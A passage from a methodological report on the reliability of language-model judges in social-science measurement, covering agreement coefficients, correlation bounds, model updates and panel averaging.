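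The reversal in the Russian study involved models that were already somewhat dated. *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* (Yin, Vu and Persico, 2026) found a similar problem with three frontier models. Economists who study AI's effect on work often have a model rate how exposed each occupation's tasks are to AI, then compare outcomes for more and less exposed workers. Yin and colleagues had the three models apply the field's most widely used rubric to identical tasks. One model's average exposure score was 3.6 times another's, and agreement between models was as low as 57%.

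The 3.6-fold gap alone could not reverse a result. If one model scored every occupation exactly 3.6 times as high as another, the regression coefficient on its scores would be 3.6 times smaller, but the sign and p-value would be the same.

Yin and colleagues used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change over time in a more exposed group with the change in a less exposed one. In a hypothetical example, employment falls by 2% in a county with many clerks and rises by 1% in a county with many teachers. If judge A gives clerical work an exposure score of 0.8 and teaching 0.3, the clerks' county is more exposed, and the estimated effect of exposure is −2 − 1, or −3 percentage points. If judge B gives clerical work 0.2 and teaching 0.3, the teachers' county is more exposed, and the same employment figures give an estimate of +3 points.

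In the actual study, the size of the coefficients for individual workers varied 2.4-fold between models. The estimate for counties was significantly negative with one model and positive but not significant with another. Two researchers using the same rubric, tasks and analysis but different models would therefore publish different conclusions, one that exposure to AI had a negative effect and the other that it had no clear effect. The difference between the two county estimates could partly reflect imprecision.

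### When the result barely changed

In other studies, a second judge has made little difference. *Disentangling Language Roles in Multilingual LLM Task Execution* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on tasks in which the instruction, the source text and the required answer could each be in English, Spanish or Chinese. In two of the three types of task, Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether answers had the right meaning. When GPT-4.1 judged the same 32,400 answers, the new ranking of the 20 models had a Spearman rank correlation of .981 with the old one, and no model moved more than two places.

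The judges disagreed on 2,393 answers, or about 7%. GPT-4.1 was more lenient, accepting 2,175 answers that Claude had rejected and rejecting only 218 that Claude had accepted. This leniency helped all the models by similar amounts, so it left most of the ranking intact. On average, the share of answers judged to have the right meaning rose by about 5 percentage points for the three Claude models, 4 for the four GPT models and 7 for the other 13.

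The scoring system also limited what the second judge could change. An answer counted as successful only if it had the right meaning, used the right language and followed the format, and the second judge affected only the meaning score. For the third type of task, fixed rules determined that score too. The models' success rates were also far apart to begin with, ranging from 54% to 84%.

The main finding was that the language of the answer matters more than the language of the source text. The finding held with both judges' labels, but the difference between the two effects was about a third smaller with GPT-4.1's labels (0.055, 95% interval 0.027 to 0.093) than with Claude's (0.084).

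*Using large language models to analyze political texts through natural language understanding* (2026), published in the *American Journal of Political Science*, also reports stable results. Models did all the scoring, placing political texts on scales for six topics, such as economic policy and immigration. Their estimates typically correlated with expert surveys at .87 to .92, about as well as two expert surveys would correlate with each other. The results remained consistent when the researchers switched to DeepSeek, Llama and Gemma.

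### What makes a result more stable?

Large effects are less likely to reverse when the annotating model changes, because the estimate has to move further to change sign. Baumann and colleagues found fewer errors as effects grew, and the clear benefit in the reading trial stayed positive under all eight models. But even a large effect can reverse, as a difference of 24 percentage points in the Russian study did under two models.

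Clear categories also help. According to the notes on the paper by Yang, Wang, Zhou and Xu, agreement is high when the evidence is explicit in the text and low when the annotator has to infer something. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) examined this more closely in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. They labelled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies themselves, without discussing them, and gave the same instructions to 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

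Models gave different labels mainly to texts that the three researchers also labelled differently. In a typical study, two models picked at random would give different labels to fewer than 10% of the texts on which all three researchers agreed, but to more than a quarter of the texts on which the researchers disagreed. Every model except the oldest agreed with the researchers about as well as the researchers agreed with each other.

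In one study, Nakamura and colleagues also rewrote the instructions with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Agreement among the researchers rose from .27 to .64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Several recent models then agreed with the researchers almost as well as the researchers agreed with each other, though two small models did worse with the longer instructions.

Baumann and colleagues, by contrast, found no link between human agreement and the risk of a wrong conclusion. This may be because they removed disputed texts, which left most tasks for which they report human agreement with a perfect score, so agreement varied too little to predict much.

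Nakamura and colleagues argue that a model's disagreement with a human label isn't necessarily an error. If they are right, some of the "wrong" conclusions in the other studies come from alternative readings of unclear texts. Nakamura and colleagues compared labels rather than rerunning the studies' analyses, so their results don't show how often the conclusions would have changed. A second team of human coders might change some conclusions too. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera point out that a 2024 study by Christopher Barrie, Alexis Palmer and Arthur Spirling compared several models with a single pool of crowdworkers, which makes the models look less stable.

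Averages over many texts are usually more stable than individual scores because independent errors largely cancel out. This made the multilingual ranking more stable, since it was based on 2,430 answers per model.

The county estimates show that averaging does not remove errors a model makes consistently. If a model rates every clerical task too low, averaging over a county's jobs will still leave the score too low in a county with many clerks.

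### From political texts to personality

In most of the political studies, as in the boiler example, a judge scores one variable and the other comes from elsewhere. Changing the judge does not change a party label or the date of a speech, just as it does not change a questionnaire score. In both fields, the result will be wrong if the judge's errors depend on the other variable, so the finding that accurate judges can give conflicting results should also apply to psychology.

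The percentages should not carry over to correlations between trait ratings and behaviour. The 31% depends on the hypotheses that Baumann and colleagues chose, about half of which compared texts with and without a certain keyword, and on their decision to give equal weight to cases with a real difference and cases without one. Nearly all these studies also use categories. A slightly stricter judge may move a text into a different category, whereas on a scale from 1 to 5 it may lower the score by only one point.

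Psychological studies may be more vulnerable in other ways, because they tend to have fewer participants than a political dataset has texts, and their correlations are often modest. In the interviews with 102 people, a correlation had to reach about .19 to be significant. Many plausible correlations between a trait and a behaviour are close to that value, and in Baumann and colleagues' data, results near the significance threshold changed most easily.

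Judging traits also usually takes more inference than judging policy topics. Among the 14 concepts Nakamura and colleagues tested, emotive rhetoric is one of the closest to a conversational style. The three researchers agreed on it no better than chance (−.02), compared with an agreement of .75 on whether a text was about taxes. They worked without training and took their definition from the published article, so trained coders would probably do better. Still, a judge rating how emotionally someone speaks faces a similar difficulty.

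Unlike these studies, the persona study by Wu and colleagues has one judge score both variables, so errors in the two scores can also be related. In its main dataset, two of the three models gave significant correlations in opposite directions for at least five of the 36 trait–style pairs, though part of each card may have changed along with the model. None of the five was among the six pairs that theory predicts, so the risk that a conclusion depends on the model is greatest for a researcher who searches the whole table for new relationships.

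## How should agreement between judges be measured, and what does it show?

Researchers who add a second judge often report only how closely its scores agree with the first judge's, without repeating the analysis using the second judge's scores. How to interpret that agreement depends on the coefficient. Some coefficients are lower when one judge scores everything higher than the other by the same amount, even though this difference doesn't change the scores' correlation with a trait.

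### Eight coefficients for the same scores

In the boiler example, suppose a third judge, C, scores every tenant's aggressiveness exactly one point lower than judge A.

| Tenant | Judge A | Judge C |
|---|---|---|
| Martin | 4 | 3 |
| Aisha | 2 | 1 |
| Joan | 4 | 3 |
| Pavel | 3 | 2 |
| Ruth | 2 | 1 |

Judges A and C never give a tenant the same score, but they put the tenants in the same order with the same gaps between them. Judge B gives three tenants the same score as judge A, but scores Martin a point lower and Ruth a point higher. The next table compares the two pairs of judges.

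| Coefficient | A and C | A and B | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 0% | 60% | chance matches, size of a disagreement |
| Cohen's kappa | −.19 | .44 | size of a disagreement |
| Weighted kappa | .62 | .67 | whether judges differ in level or in order |
| Krippendorff's alpha | .57 | .70 | whether judges differ in level or in order |
| Intraclass correlation, absolute | .67 | .67 | whether judges differ in level or in order |
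| Intraclass correlation, consistency | 1.00 | .67 | differences in average |
| Pearson correlation | 1.00 | .71 | differences in average and spread |
| Spearman correlation | 1.00 | .71 | everything except order |

The correlation between agreeableness and aggressiveness is −.47 with either judge A's or judge C's scores, but +.22 with judge B's. Yet on five of the eight agreement coefficients, judge B agrees with judge A at least as well as judge C does. A researcher who chose a second judge by percent agreement, kappa or alpha would choose judge B, whose scores reverse the sign of the correlation.

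### How the coefficients work

Percent agreement is the share of texts that get the same score from both judges. Some of those matches would happen by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for them:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Judge A gave 40% of the tenants a 2, 20% a 3 and 40% a 4. Judge B gave those scores to 20%, 60% and 20% of the tenants. If the judges had assigned these scores independently of each other, they would have matched (.4 × .2) + (.2 × .6) + (.4 × .2), or 28%, of the time. They actually matched 60% of the time, so kappa is (.60 − .28) / (1 − .28), or .44.

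Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one label is rare. Suppose two judges each label five of 100 conversations as hostile, but only one conversation gets that label from both. They agree on 92 of the 100, but kappa is only .16. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) found this pattern when Llama, Olmo and Qwen models labelled the treatment advice in chatbot answers. Kappa averaged .118, and in one category the percent agreement was high only because the labels were unbalanced.

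*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports percent agreement alongside kappa and alpha because, when one label dominates, both coefficients can be low or unstable even though the judges usually match. For a study of correlations, the low kappa is more useful than the percent agreement, because a correlation between extraversion and hostility depends heavily on who wrote the few hostile conversations. These two judges agree on only one of the nine conversations that either labelled hostile.

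Ordinary kappa treats a difference of one point like a difference of four. Weighted kappa gives larger differences more weight, in the table above by squaring them. Krippendorff's alpha can do the same. *Metric Match* (2026), a paper on choosing texts for testing judges, gives the formula as

α = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

For judges A and B, the average squared difference between their two scores for the same tenant is 0.4. The average squared difference between any two of their ten scores, whichever tenants they belong to, is 1.33. Alpha is 1 − 0.4/1.33, or .70. *Rating Roulette* (2025), which studies how much a judge's scores vary from run to run, prefers alpha to kappa because it works with any number of raters, handles missing scores and lets the researcher choose a distance measure that suits the scale.

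The intraclass correlation splits the variance in the scores into three parts: differences between texts, differences between the judges' averages, and a remainder. The absolute version is

variance between texts / (variance between texts + variance between judges + remainder)

The consistency version leaves out the variance between judges. Both pairs of judges have an absolute-agreement value of .67. The value for A and C falls short of 1 entirely because their average ratings differ by one point, while A and B have the same average and fall short entirely because they disagree about particular tenants.

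Pearson's correlation doesn't change if one judge adds a constant to every score or multiplies every score by a positive constant. Spearman's doesn't either, and because it uses only ranks, it is 1 even if one judge scores three texts 1, 2 and 3 and the other scores them 1, 2 and 5. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, also reports the average size of the difference in points, because a judge that is always too strict can still have a high correlation with human graders. It reports kappa for pass/fail decisions too, since a high correlation doesn't guarantee that two graders pass the same candidates.

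The choice of coefficient can also change how agreement among judges compares with agreement among people. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, agreement among three models was 2.1 times that among three human examiners when measured by alpha, but only 1.5 times when measured by the average pairwise kappa or Spearman correlation. Much of the gap came from one examiner. Without that person, the human alpha was .76, within the models' range of .73 to .80. These figures come from just 15 exam answers.

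If a study reports a Pearson correlation between judges' scores and a trait, the most relevant measure of agreement is the Pearson correlation between the judges' scores. A study that compares averages, or counts how many speakers pass a threshold, needs a coefficient of absolute agreement. In both cases, how well each judge agrees with itself limits how well the judges can agree with each other. If two runs of judge A correlate at .80 and two runs of judge B at .70, random variation alone limits the expected correlation between the judges to about √(.80 × .70), or .75.

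*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) compared judges with people using Pearson's correlation, kappa and alpha. The three coefficients showed broadly similar patterns and gave little information about why ratings disagreed.

### How far can a trait correlation move?

Suppose the scores of judges A and B correlate at a, and a trait correlates with judge A's scores at t. The trait's correlation with judge B's scores can then lie anywhere in the range

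at ± √((1 − a²)(1 − t²))

To see why, put all three variables on a scale with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Judge B's scores consist of a times judge A's scores plus a leftover part that is unrelated to judge A's scores. The trait consists of t times judge A's scores plus a leftover part of its own. The correlation between the trait and judge B's scores is then

at + c√((1 − a²)(1 − t²))

where c is the correlation between the two leftovers. Nothing about a or t determines c, which can take any value from −1 to +1. The proof in *when is correlation transitive*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also shows that both ends of the range are attainable.

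The table applies the formula to a trait that correlates with judge A's scores at .30.

| Correlation between judges | Trait correlation if c = 0 | If c is between −.3 and +.3 | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| .50 | .15 | −.10 to .40 | −.68 to .98 |
| .80 | .24 | .07 to .41 | −.33 to .81 |
| .90 | .27 | .15 to .39 | −.15 to .69 |
| .95 | .29 | .20 to .37 | −.01 to .58 |

Assume that one judge's scores correlate at .30 with a trait. If the two judges correlate at .80, which many researchers would regard as good, the second judge's scores could still have anything from a moderate negative to a very strong positive correlation with the trait. The two judges in the study by Nagao and colleagues correlated at only .50 on agreeableness, so almost any correlation with the trait would be possible. R-bloggers' *Correlation is not transitive, in general at least* shows that the sign of the second judge's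 correlation with the trait is certain only if a² + t² is greater than 1, where a is the correlation between the judges and t is the first judge's correlation with the trait. With t at .30, the judges would have to correlate at more than .954.

These limits show which correlations are possible, not which are likely. For judges that correlate at .95, a trait correlation of zero would require a c of −.96. The part of judge B's scores that differs from judge A's would then have to run almost exactly opposite to the part of the trait that judge A's scores miss, which is hard to imagine in real data. At .80, the required c is −.42, which is much easier to believe if, for instance, one judge scores exclamation marks as anger and the other scores them as enthusiasm. The LessWrong post shows that the correlation averages a × t over all "generic" variables, but commenters point out that knowing what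 drives the correlations gives a better estimate. In the boiler example, judges A and B correlate at .71 and c is about .90, an extreme value that five rows of data can easily produce.

The limits are wider if the judge also scores the trait, as in the persona study, because changing the judge then changes both sets of scores. A correlation can be treated as the cosine of an angle, so .30 corresponds to 72.5 degrees and .95 to 18.2 degrees. If two judges' scores correlate at .95, switching judges for one variable can change the angle by up to 18.2 degrees, and switching for both can change it by up to 36.4. A correlation of .30 could then become anything from −.32 to .81, even though the judges agree at .95 on both the trait and the behaviour.

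Once a second judge has scored the texts, researchers do not need these limits. They can compute the trait correlation with each judge's scores and put a paired bootstrap interval around the difference.

### Seven models and 1,946 earnings calls

In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) measured how much judges agreed and how that agreement affected a result. They used 1,946 earnings calls, in which executives of large American companies discuss their results with analysts. Seven models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba, scored the executives' answers to questions, using identical prompts and a temperature of 0. The 13 measures included sentiment, how clearly managers answered, and aspects of corporate culture such as integrity.

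The rank correlation between two models averaged .52, but the average ranged from .85 for sentiment to .23 for how specific the answers were. Boustanifar and Mansouri also split the variance in the scores as the intraclass correlation does. The "calls" column below gives the share due to differences between calls that the models agree on. The "level" column gives the share due to some models scoring everything higher than others, and the remainder is mostly disagreement about particular calls. The last column gives the range of results when they used each model's scores to predict the company's share-price reaction, in percentage points per standard deviation of the score.

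| Measure | Rank correlation | Calls | Level | Remainder | Estimated effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | .85 | 74% | 10% | 16% | 0.9 to 1.4 |
| Uncertainty | .64 | 21% | 62% | 17% | −1.1 to −0.4 |
| Climate risk | .58 | 59% | 10% | 31% | −0.4 to 0.2 |
| Management clarity | .53 | 26% | 29% | 45% | −0.1 to 0.3 |
| Corporate culture | .49 | 30% | 36% | 34% | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| Integrity | .32 | 13% | 59% | 28% | 0.1 to 0.4 |
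| Specificity ratio | .23 | 4% | 68% | 28% | −0.1 to 0.4 |
| Average of all 13 | .52 | 34% | 33% | 32% | |

On average, about half of the disagreement between models was about level, which would not affect a correlation. By an absolute coefficient, the models agree slightly less about uncertainty (21%) than about management clarity (26%). But most of the disagreement about uncertainty is about level, so the models rank the calls more similarly on uncertainty than on clarity. All seven models give a significant negative effect for uncertainty, while the effect for clarity is significant with only one model and changes sign between models.

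Closer agreement in rank did not always mean more stable estimates. The models agreed more about climate risk than about integrity, but the estimated effect of climate risk ranged from significantly negative with Qwen's scores to slightly positive with Mistral's, while integrity had a positive effect with all seven models' scores. A test of whether the seven effects were equal rejected equality for sentiment, even though agreement was highest there, but not for corporate culture, probably partly because smaller effects make differences harder to detect.

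The sentiment results also show that real results can stay well within the limits. Dividing the effects by the standard deviation of the returns gives standardised values of roughly .14 to .21. If two judges' scores correlate at .85 and one judge's scores correlate at .21 with returns, the other's could correlate with returns anywhere from −.34 to .69.

Some of the disagreement arose because the models interpreted the same construct differently. In one call, Best Buy executives discussed import tariffs. OpenAI's model gave the call a political-risk score of 0.75 and cited the tariffs in its explanation. Alibaba's Qwen scored it 0, although its explanation also mentioned them. Qwen and Anthropic's model each gave a political-risk score of 0 to more than 99% of the calls. This left almost no variation to correlate with other measures, so Boustanifar and Mansouri excluded both models from the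 political-risk measure.

The models disagreed even when the prompt defined a measure precisely. For the specificity ratio, it told them to count names, dates, amounts of money and similar details, then divide by the number of words. The median count of details ranged from 12 with OpenAI's model to 100 with Google's, and the models' word counts ranged from about a tenth of the true number to more than twice it. Substituting the true word counts raised the average rank correlation from .23 to .47. Ordinary software is better suited to this kind of counting.

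The models' stated confidence did not help identify unreliable scores. When both models in a pair were relatively confident, their average correlation fell from .52 to .48. The models also did not disagree most about the calls that divided analysts and investors. Boustanifar and Mansouri take this as evidence that much of the disagreement comes from the models and not from ambiguous answers. That test is indirect, since analysts can interpret an answer the same way and still expect different profits.

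The seven models were inexpensive ones chosen in November 2025. In September 2026, newer models from OpenAI and Google rescored 250 of the calls. The correlation between the two companies' models rose from .37 to .61 for the specificity ratio and from .68 to .73 for management clarity, but barely changed for sentiment (.91 to .92).

### Judges can agree and still be wrong

The average of the seven models' sentiment scores correlated at only .29 with a standard measure that counts positive and negative words. The models may well be more accurate, since word counts are a crude measure of sentiment, but their agreement with one another cannot show this. Two judges would agree 100% of the time if they both gave every conversation a 3, regardless of its sentiment.

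In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges respond when the construct itself changes. The construct was overclaiming, which means making a scientific statement that goes beyond its evidence. They made small edits to sentences, some of which changed only the format, tone or word order. Other edits made the claim broader or more certain, for example by turning a method that "may improve performance in this basin" into one that improves it in all basins. Three people compared the versions without knowing which had been edited, and an edit counted only if a majority confirmed its intended effect.

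Seven judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the edits that left the claim unchanged, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that made the claim go further. The high figure is partly a result of the design, because Chen and colleagues set a cut-off on each judge's graded scores so that at least 90% of the irrelevant edits would leave the verdict unchanged. The low figure also depends on that cut-off, since a looser one would have caught more real changes but produced more false alarms.

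A judge's consistency was a poor guide to how well it detected real changes in the construct. Claude Haiku 4.5 detected the most (56%), but its agreement with itself when it graded the same sentences again was only .41. Llama 4 Scout's self-agreement was .97, but it detected only 9% of the changes, so a researcher who selected a judge for repeatability would have chosen one that missed most of them.

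The method carries over to ratings of agreeableness or aggressiveness, but these percentages don't, because overclaiming is not a personality trait. A researcher could make one version of Martin's messages with the spelling corrected, which should leave his aggressiveness score unchanged, and another without the remark about the idiot, which should lower it. Human raters would need to confirm both expectations, because people don't always agree on which edits matter. In the study by Chen and colleagues, one of the three annotators thought that adding a descriptive detail changed a claim, while the other two almost never did.

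A judge can also give the right score for the wrong reason. Pita (2026), in *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?*, calls an instrument "theory-naive" if it bases its codes on something that only correlates with the construct. For example, a judge that scores aggressiveness by counting rude words will often agree with human coders, but it will wrongly rate friends who swear at each other affectionately as aggressive.

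Human coders can take the same shortcut. Pita cites a study by Sandra Matz and colleagues in which ChatGPT and human raters read speed-dating transcripts and judged how attracted the speakers were. Their ratings correlated at .21 to .35 with each other, but at only about .12 with whether the couple exchanged contact details. Both treated negative wording as a sign of rejection, although it weakly predicted attraction in these conversations. Agreement with people therefore does not prove that ratings are valid either, though the task here was to predict an outcome, not to code what the text expressed.

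Pita's remedy, "grain calibration", starts by splitting a construct into the parts that its theory requires. For verbal aggressiveness, these might be whether a message expresses anger, whether the anger is directed at the other person, and whether the message belittles them. The judge answers each question separately and quotes the words that support its answer. A stated rule, with weights fitted to human codes, then combines the answers into a score. If anger gets all the weight and its target gets none, the researcher knows that the score does not distinguish anger at the other person from anger about something else, such as a boiler, and revises the questions.

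This makes errors easier to trace, but the judge could still use a shortcut to answer each smaller question, and a supporting quotation doesn't prove that the answer depended on it. Weights fitted to human codes can also reproduce the coders' mistakes. Pita describes the procedure without fully demonstrating it. *Trusting sovereign language models as scientific instruments* (2026) applies the procedure to a Portuguese model and says that it provides evidence about how the instrument reaches its codes, but does not establish that the codes predict anything or hold for other populations.

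### Checking agreement along the trait

A single agreement coefficient for the whole sample can hide the errors that matter most for a correlation, which are those that rise or fall with the trait or any other predictor in the analysis. In Yang and Wang's medical example, the model's error rate must be the same for patients given the new drug as for those given a standard comparator, and the same after short hospital stays as after long ones.

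Two judges' scores allow a partial check, because

covariance(trait, B) − covariance(trait, A) = covariance(trait, B − A)

The researcher subtracts judge A's score from judge B's for each text and plots the difference against the trait. In the boiler example, the difference is −1 for Martin, the least agreeable tenant, +1 for Ruth, the most agreeable, and 0 for everyone else. A line fitted to these points rises by 0.8 points of aggressiveness for each point of agreeableness, which is enough to reverse the correlation. For judges A and C, the difference is −1 for everyone, so the line is flat and the correlation stays the same. If the judges use very different amounts of the scale, the researcher should standardise each judge's scores first. The slope then equals the change in the correlation divided by the trait's standard deviation.

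The same subtraction can be done within groups, such as men and women, native and non-native speakers, or the lowest, middle and highest third on the trait. The average difference within each group shows whether one judge gives that group higher scores than the other judge does. The correlation between the judges within each group is harder to interpret, because it falls when people in the group are very similar, even if the judges' disagreements are no larger than elsewhere. Reporting the average size of the disagreement in points avoids this problem. Both measures are imprecise for small groups.

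A study by Julian Ashwin and colleagues, which Pita also describes, shows that an overall agreement figure can hide errors that differ between groups of speakers. Four models coded 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts, using 19 codes that trained sociologists had developed. For ten of the codes, the best model's errors were related to who was speaking. For low educational ambition, its errors were 48% more negative for refugees than for hosts, and 49% more positive for parents of sons than for parents of daughters. Errors of that size could reverse the sign of a relationship. A classifier trained on the sociologists' codes had such errors for only one of the 19, so the difficulty of coding the interviews does not alone explain the model's errors.

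Ashwin and colleagues could detect these errors because they had human codes to compare against. Subtracting one judge's scores from another's would have revealed only the errors they did not share. If both judges had misjudged the refugees by the same amount, the difference between their scores would have been zero in every group.

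## Does a newer judge, a stronger judge or a panel solve the problem?

Switching to a better judge model or averaging the scores of several judges can make the scores more accurate. But updating a model replaces the judge, so it can change a correlation just as switching to another company's model can. Averaging doesn't remove errors that all the judges share.

### Origin, order and resolution

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, describe a judge as a function that turns a text x into a score:

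score = g(w · z(x) + b)

Here z(x) is the judge's assessment of the text on several criteria, which for verbal aggressiveness might be anger and belittling. The weight of each criterion is w, and b is a constant added for every text. The function g converts the total into a point on the rating scale. A new version of a model can differ from the old one in b, w or g, and each change affects a correlation differently.

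If only b changes, the origin of the scale moves and the texts stay in the same order. In the boiler example, judge C scores every tenant one point lower than judge A, but the correlation with agreeableness is the same. Models often differ in this way. In *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?* (2026), 34 models rated 12 persona profiles and largely agreed on their order, but their average scores differed. A shift in origin can still change Pearson's r slightly if it pushes many scores against the top or bottom of the scale, because that compresses the gaps between them.

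A change in the relative weights can change how texts are ranked. Suppose the old version gives anger and belittling a weight of 1 each, and the new one gives anger 0.5 and belittling 1.5. A message with 2 points for anger and 1 for belittling scores 3 under the old version, as does a message with 1 for anger and 2 for belittling. Under the new version, they score 2.5 and 3.5. No formula can convert the old scores into the new ones, because both messages have the same old score. Zhang and Yang prove that if the new weights are not proportional to the old ones and the texts vary enough, the two versions will rank some pairs of texts in opposite orders. The correlation with a trait can then rise or fall, depending on how the trait relates to the criteria that gained weight.

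If g becomes nearly flat, the judge gives different texts the same score. If it gave all five tenants a 3, the correlation with agreeableness would be undefined, because the denominator in the formula for r would be zero. With one 4 and four 3s, r would be −.71 if Martin got the 4 and +.71 if Ruth did.

### Three updates

Zhang and Yang tested updates to three open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep unchanged, used as judges. The judges scored machine-learning research proposals, which were based on conference submissions that human reviewers had already rated. Of the 348 proposals, 48 were "anchors", a reference set that included 12 sound proposals and 12 flawed ones.

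The table shows the results for the other proposals, except in the last row, which uses the anchors. Rank agreement is Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two sets of scores put every pair of texts in the same order and about 0 if their orders are unrelated.

| | Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | Gemma 3 to 4 | Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in average score, in standard deviations | +0.33 | −0.11 | +0.45 |
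| Rank agreement, old with new | .61 | .51 | .18 |
| Rank agreement, two runs of the old version | .70 | .70 | .34 |
| Rank agreement, two runs of the new version | .68 | .82 | .76 |
| Pairs of proposals with tied scores | 18% | 26% | 86% |
| Gap between sound and flawed anchors, old and new | 1.88, 3.17 | 1.00, 3.92 | 0.73, 0.24 |

The new Mistral version gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote a specific explanation for each one and, when asked to list defects, found more in the flawed anchors than in the sound ones, but its final scores mostly failed to reflect such differences. Rewording the prompt restored part of the spread in scores, while changing the temperature did not. When the same version reviewed 48 pieces of computer code, no single score accounted for more than 31% of the results. A researcher therefore can't tell from a model's name, or from its performance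 elsewhere, whether it will distinguish between the texts in a particular study.

The Gemma update barely changed the average score, but it lowered scores by 0.80 standard deviations for the proposals that human reviewers liked least and raised them by 0.43 for those they liked most. The new version's scores had a rank correlation of .59 with the reviewers' ratings of soundness, compared with .29 to .35 for the other five judges, including the old Gemma. A researcher studying that relationship would have found it much stronger after the update. The reviewers' ratings suggest that the new version is also the better judge. Without such ratings, a researcher could not tell from a changed correlation which version was better.

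The new Mistral version is one of those five judges, so its scores still correlated with the reviewers' ratings at about .3. However, it gave the same score to all but roughly 15 of the 220 proposals, so the correlation depends on those few.

A newer or larger model can be stricter or more lenient. GPT-5.5 scored 220 proposals 0.73 standard deviations lower than GPT-5.4 did, while DeepSeek's larger V4 model scored the anchors 0.42 higher than its smaller one. Giving both versions the same list of facts about a proposal closed little of the gap, so differences in subject knowledge don't fully explain it. Switching to another developer's model usually changed the ratings more than an update did. The median rank agreement between models from different families was .30.

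### A check of about 200 calls

Zhang and Yang propose testing a new version on the anchors before it scores anything that matters. The test takes about 200 calls to the models:

1. Score the anchors with both versions, more than once.
2. If the new version gives over half of them the same score, or hardly separates the sound from the flawed, don't use it.
3. If the two versions' rankings differ more than repeated runs of either version do, rescore all the texts with the new version or keep the old one.
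4. If only the level of the scores has moved, convert the old scores to the new scale.

For a study of correlations, the third step matters most. By that standard, all three updates changed the ranking, because the old and new versions agreed with each other less than either agreed with itself. That includes the Qwen update, which Zhang and Yang describe as mainly a change of origin. The fourth step matters if a provider updates the judge halfway through a study. If the judge scored most of the introverts before the update and most of the extraverts after it, a shift in level alone would look like an effect of extraversion.

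The test is limited because Zhang and Yang set its thresholds after seeing much of the data. It gave plausible diagnoses for the GPT and DeepSeek pairs, but the anchors underestimated the GPT shift (0.45 standard deviations, compared with 0.73 in the larger set). Zhang and Yang found that about 24 anchors are enough for judges that work normally, provided the set includes clearly good and clearly bad examples. To use the test, a personality researcher would need conversations already known to be high or low on the trait.

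### Are stronger judges more dependable?

A larger judge helps on some tasks but not on others. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compares four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model. The judges chose the better of two answers on three of the datasets and rated single answers on three levels on the fourth. The table gives the share of judgements that matched the reference labels.

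| Dataset | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 32B | Best judge tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar (deliberately tricky pairs) | .463 | .678 | .900 (GLM-5.1) |
| PandaLM (varied pairs) | .779 | .769 | .857 (MiniMax M2.7) |
| Chatbot Arena (users' preferences) | .625 | .688 | .742 (mimo-v2-pro) |
| Judge's Verdict (ratings of technical answers) | .595 | .530 | .680 (GLM-5.1) |

Only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters brought a clear improvement, and only on LLMBar and Chatbot Arena. No MiniMax release differed significantly from the one before it. Three models each came first on at least one dataset, so a general ranking of judges would not have identified the best one for each task. Baumann and colleagues also found that errors in political annotation fell as models got larger, but each increase in size helped less.

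Stronger judges were less biased, but some bias remained. When Yang and colleagues swapped the order of the two answers, Qwen3 1.7B changed its verdict 32% of the time and MiniMax M2.7 changed its verdict 14.7% of the time. A measure of bias towards padded answers fell from .547 for the smallest Qwen3 to about .13 for the MiniMax models. Answer order doesn't matter when a judge rates one conversation at a time, but length might, for instance if extraverts write longer messages.

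A strong judge can also be sensitive to how the researcher words the request. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) gave 25 judges 880 items, each with two instructions that asked for the same thing in different words. It also repeated each instruction unchanged to separate the effect of wording from ordinary randomness. When judges rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, rewording reduced exact agreement by 18 percentage points more than repetition did. On three tasks with only two possible answers, the difference was 3 to 6 percentage points. Most studies of personality and conversational style use a scale like the 1-to-5 one. However, many of the changed ratings moved by only one point on the scale, which would affect a correlation less than the drop in exact agreement suggests.

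Bellibatlu and colleagues found that size didn't predict stability among three Qwen3 models. On one task, the mid-sized model was the most stable and the largest was the least stable. Age didn't predict stability either. Among the 16 judges with usable results on all four tasks, the most stable, Gemini 3.7 Flash, and the least stable, Llama 4 Scout, were both recent models. However, the study did not control for age and tested no OpenAI models.

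A noisy judge can also look robust to rewording. One DeepSeek judge gave the same coherence rating 63.0% of the time when the wording stayed the same and 62.8% when it changed. The judge already disagreed with itself on more than a third of the summaries without any rewording, which is the only reason rewording seems to have had no effect.

### What averaging removes

Suppose k judges score the same text, their errors all have variance σ², and the errors of any two judges correlate at ρ. The variance of the average is the sum of k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, divided by k²:

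variance of the average error = [kσ² + k(k − 1)ρσ²] / k² = σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

Adding judges to the panel shrinks the (1 − ρ) term but not the ρ term. If each judge's error has a standard deviation of 0.5 points and the errors are independent, averaging five judges reduces the standard deviation to 0.22. If the errors correlate at .5, five judges reduce it only to 0.39, and no number of judges can bring it below 0.35.

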